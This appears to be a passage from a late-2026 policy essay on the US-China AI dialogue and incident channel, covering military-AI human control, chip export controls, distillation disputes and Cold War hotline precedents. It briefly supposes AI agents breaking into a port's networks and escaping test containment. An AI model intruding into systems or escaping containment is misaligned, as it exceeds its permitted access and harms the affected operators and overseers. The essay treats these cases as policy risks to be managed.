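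The American and Chinese announcements are nearly the same in substance. Both describe a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for incidents, without defining an incident. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), while China promised it "in" November.

The White House also announced that the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese release, reproduced in Global Times' *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), calls it AI throughout. The difference is harmless as long as both governments mean the same systems. But since they gave different accounts of the name, they may find it much harder to agree on which accidents to report.

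The two militaries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to the Chinese release. This could matter as much as the AI channel, since an army that thinks it is under attack will probably call the other army first. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that working-level contacts could make stability "more durable and institutionalized", as Fortune reported. He has a point, because relations that depend on two leaders liking each other can break down if they argue or an election replaces one of them.

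### What Shenzhen settled

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Nine days earlier, Bessent had said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

According to Bessent, the main result on AI was an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use it, but his wording left the scope unclear. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) describes an interview in which he first spoke of "any military decisions", then of "major military actions". An agreement that covers only major actions would allow a general to approve an offensive and leave AI systems to choose all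 1,000 targets, whereas the broader version would require a human to take part in choosing each one.

At the meeting, Xi called for coordination on AI security and for human control of the technology, while Trump repeated his opposition to global rules (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). Xi's position is compatible with Bessent's account but less specific about weapons. Neither side has explained how it would check the other's compliance.

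As of early December, neither government appears to have published the details that would make the incident channel usable. Before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes found no public statement of who would staff it, what would trigger an alert or how either side should respond to one. It is also unclear whether the leaders' meeting counted as the exchange promised for November. Staffing is a problem because economic officials negotiated the channel. They can set it up, but whoever receives a warning must understand computer networks and be able to reach a senior military officer at any hour.

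### Why the trigger matters

Christopher LaRoche warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack, EconoTimes reports. A made-up case shows how much the criteria matter. An AI agent from the imaginary San Francisco company breaks into a Chinese port's computers, and officials in Beijing think an accident and an attack are equally likely. They expect Washington to send a warning after 90% of accidents and a false warning after 30% of attacks.

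If a warning arrives, Beijing should lower its estimate of an attack from 50% to 25%. If none arrives, it should raise the estimate to almost 88%, since an innocent government would normally have called. If the two sides have never agreed on what counts as an incident, and Washington reports only half of its accidents, a warning lowers the estimate only to about 38%, and silence raises it only to 58%. A clear definition therefore makes both a warning and its absence more informative.

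It also makes an innocent failure to call more dangerous. The US government can warn Beijing only about accidents it knows of, and no federal law requires the San Francisco company to report them. California's SB 53 normally gives a developer 15 days to report to the state. The intrusion into Hugging Face lasted five days. A similar attack on a Chinese port could be over, and China might already have retaliated, before the company's report was due. For the channel to work well, the United States therefore needs something close to the binding reporting rule it has avoided passing.

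### Chips stay off the table

The two governments discussed accidents but kept export controls, the most valuable item, out of the talks. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Beijing has consistently wanted to reopen the issue, but the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said September's talks excluded it, according to Stanciuc.

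The controls had a large gap, because Chinese companies could rent Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. A new American rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China can still buy Nvidia's less advanced H200 with a licence. Bessent said Chinese orders had been scarce because China was trying to build its own chips.

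The rule could slow Chinese AI far more than most safety rules would. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses remote access entirely, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026). That implies a delay of about six months, or about 7 points on the Epoch index, compared with 1.2 points for a 30-day wait before release.

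Supporters of the controls can argue that keeping the less cautious side behind gives the other side more time for safety work. Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. The argument about time works only if American developers use that time for safety, but in September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the lead. Chinese officials can reasonably conclude that the controls are meant to keep China behind, whatever its safety record.

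Congress may make chip export controls harder to trade away. On 3 December, it was considering stricter controls for the annual defence bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (December 2026). At present, a president could offer China better chips in return for inspections of its data centres. If Congress set the limits in law, he might need its permission first. That constraint could also make it easier to convince China that the United States will relax the controls only for a serious concession.

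### The quarrel over copying

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. A developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. This costs much less than developing the same abilities from scratch. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

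On 8 September, less than two weeks before the Manhattan talks, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation (The Next Web, September 2026, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). Chinese officials had defended distillation in July as a standard technique (Reuters, November 2026, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*). An American official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

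How much American safety rules would narrow the country's lead over China depends on how much Chinese companies rely on copying American models through distillation. If they rely on it heavily, a 30-day wait before an American release will delay them too, because they can't copy a model they can't reach. If they would progress nearly as fast without copying, a long American pause would let them catch up. Officials who blame distillation for China's progress therefore have less reason to fear a short wait at home.

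The dispute also limits what the two sides can teach each other about safety. American companies that suspect their rivals of copying won't want to explain how their models work. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with technical information that isn't sensitive. Methods for containing agents in a test environment would be a good choice, since a company gains little by withholding them from a rival whose escaped agents could get into its own network.

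### What made the Cold War agreements work

Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some people have compared the AI channel to the "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. The original hotline of 1963 was a teletype machine, which printed messages. During the Cuban missile crisis the year before, American officials had needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Both governments had seen that a slow message could lead to nuclear war.

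The hotline between Washington and Moscow worked partly because operators staffed it day and night and tested it every hour. The two sides didn't have to agree on what counted as a crisis, because their leaders decided when to write. During the 1967 Arab-Israeli war, after Israeli forces attacked the American ship Liberty, President Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that US aircraft were flying to help it. Soviet commanders could see the aircraft and might otherwise have thought that America was joining the war.

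The 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement dealt with smaller dangers, such as American and Soviet warships following each other so closely that they sometimes collided. It forbade crews to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships, set out signals for ships manoeuvring near each other, and required notice of dangerous exercises. Naval attachés exchanged information about incidents, and officers met every year to review them.

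| | Hotline, 1963 | Incidents at Sea, 1972 | AI channel, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who uses it | National leaders | Ships' crews and naval attachés | Not announced |
| What triggers it | A leader's decision | Close encounters and dangerous exercises | An undefined "incident" |
| What follows | A reply from the other leader | Reports and a yearly review | Not announced |
| Form | Signed memorandum | Signed agreement | Separate public statements |

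The political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones called the naval agreement "a quiet success" in 1985. Both navies had sailors at risk, so each gained from the rules even when their governments were barely speaking, and neither had to give up any ships. Naval officers who understood the danger handled complaints out of public view. The negotiators never agreed on a minimum distance between ships, which suggests that an AI agreement could also start before every term is exact.

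An AI accident is harder to handle than a naval confrontation because a captain can see whose ship is threatening his, while the operators of a hacked port may not know whose AI agent is in their network. They would need technical records from the agent's developer as well as a diplomatic message.

Washington and Beijing also have a worse record of crisis communication than Washington and Soviet Moscow did. In August 2022, China cancelled maritime safety talks to protest against an American politician's visit to Taiwan. The two defence ministries have had a telephone link since 2008, but China's defence minister declined an American call in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Beijing has tended to treat such contacts as a benefit of good relations, although they are most useful when relations are bad. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy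 (2026) therefore rightly emphasise making a habit of talking. Monthly tests with routine messages would show, before a crisis, whether anyone answers.

### First step or substitute?

People who favour small agreements can point out that larger ones have sometimes followed soon after. Less than two months after the hotline agreement, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. American and Soviet leaders signed their first major limits on nuclear missiles in 1972, the day after the Incidents at Sea agreement.

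Negotiators had been working on the missile limits since 1969, so the naval agreement did not lead to them. A common wish to reduce the danger probably produced both. Small agreements can still help by creating what a larger one needs, such as shared definitions and officials who know their counterparts. If the United States and China defined an AI incident for their channel, other governments could adopt it. The Center on International Cooperation thinks the US-China deal and the UN's work might eventually converge in this way.

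The test ban also weakened pressure for a complete ban, because it ended most of the radioactive fallout that had alarmed the public. The United States and the Soviet Union moved their tests underground, and each carried out more tests after the treaty than before. Governments did not agree on a complete ban until 1996, and it has still not entered into force. An AI channel could likewise weaken pressure for broader limits by preventing the most frightening misunderstandings while both countries went on building more dangerous systems.

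The Trump administration has already presented the dialogue as a limit on wider governance, and currently treats the channel as a substitute for broader agreements. When the administration announced the deal, Michael Kratsios repeated his warning about a drift towards global governance (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The administration has also asked the G20, a group of large economies, not to govern AI.

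Even so, refusing the channel would not bring a treaty any closer, because Trump rejected global AI rules before the deal and would almost certainly have kept rejecting them without it. The more practical complaint is that the two countries agreed to warn only each other, so Australia would not have received a warning under the September texts.
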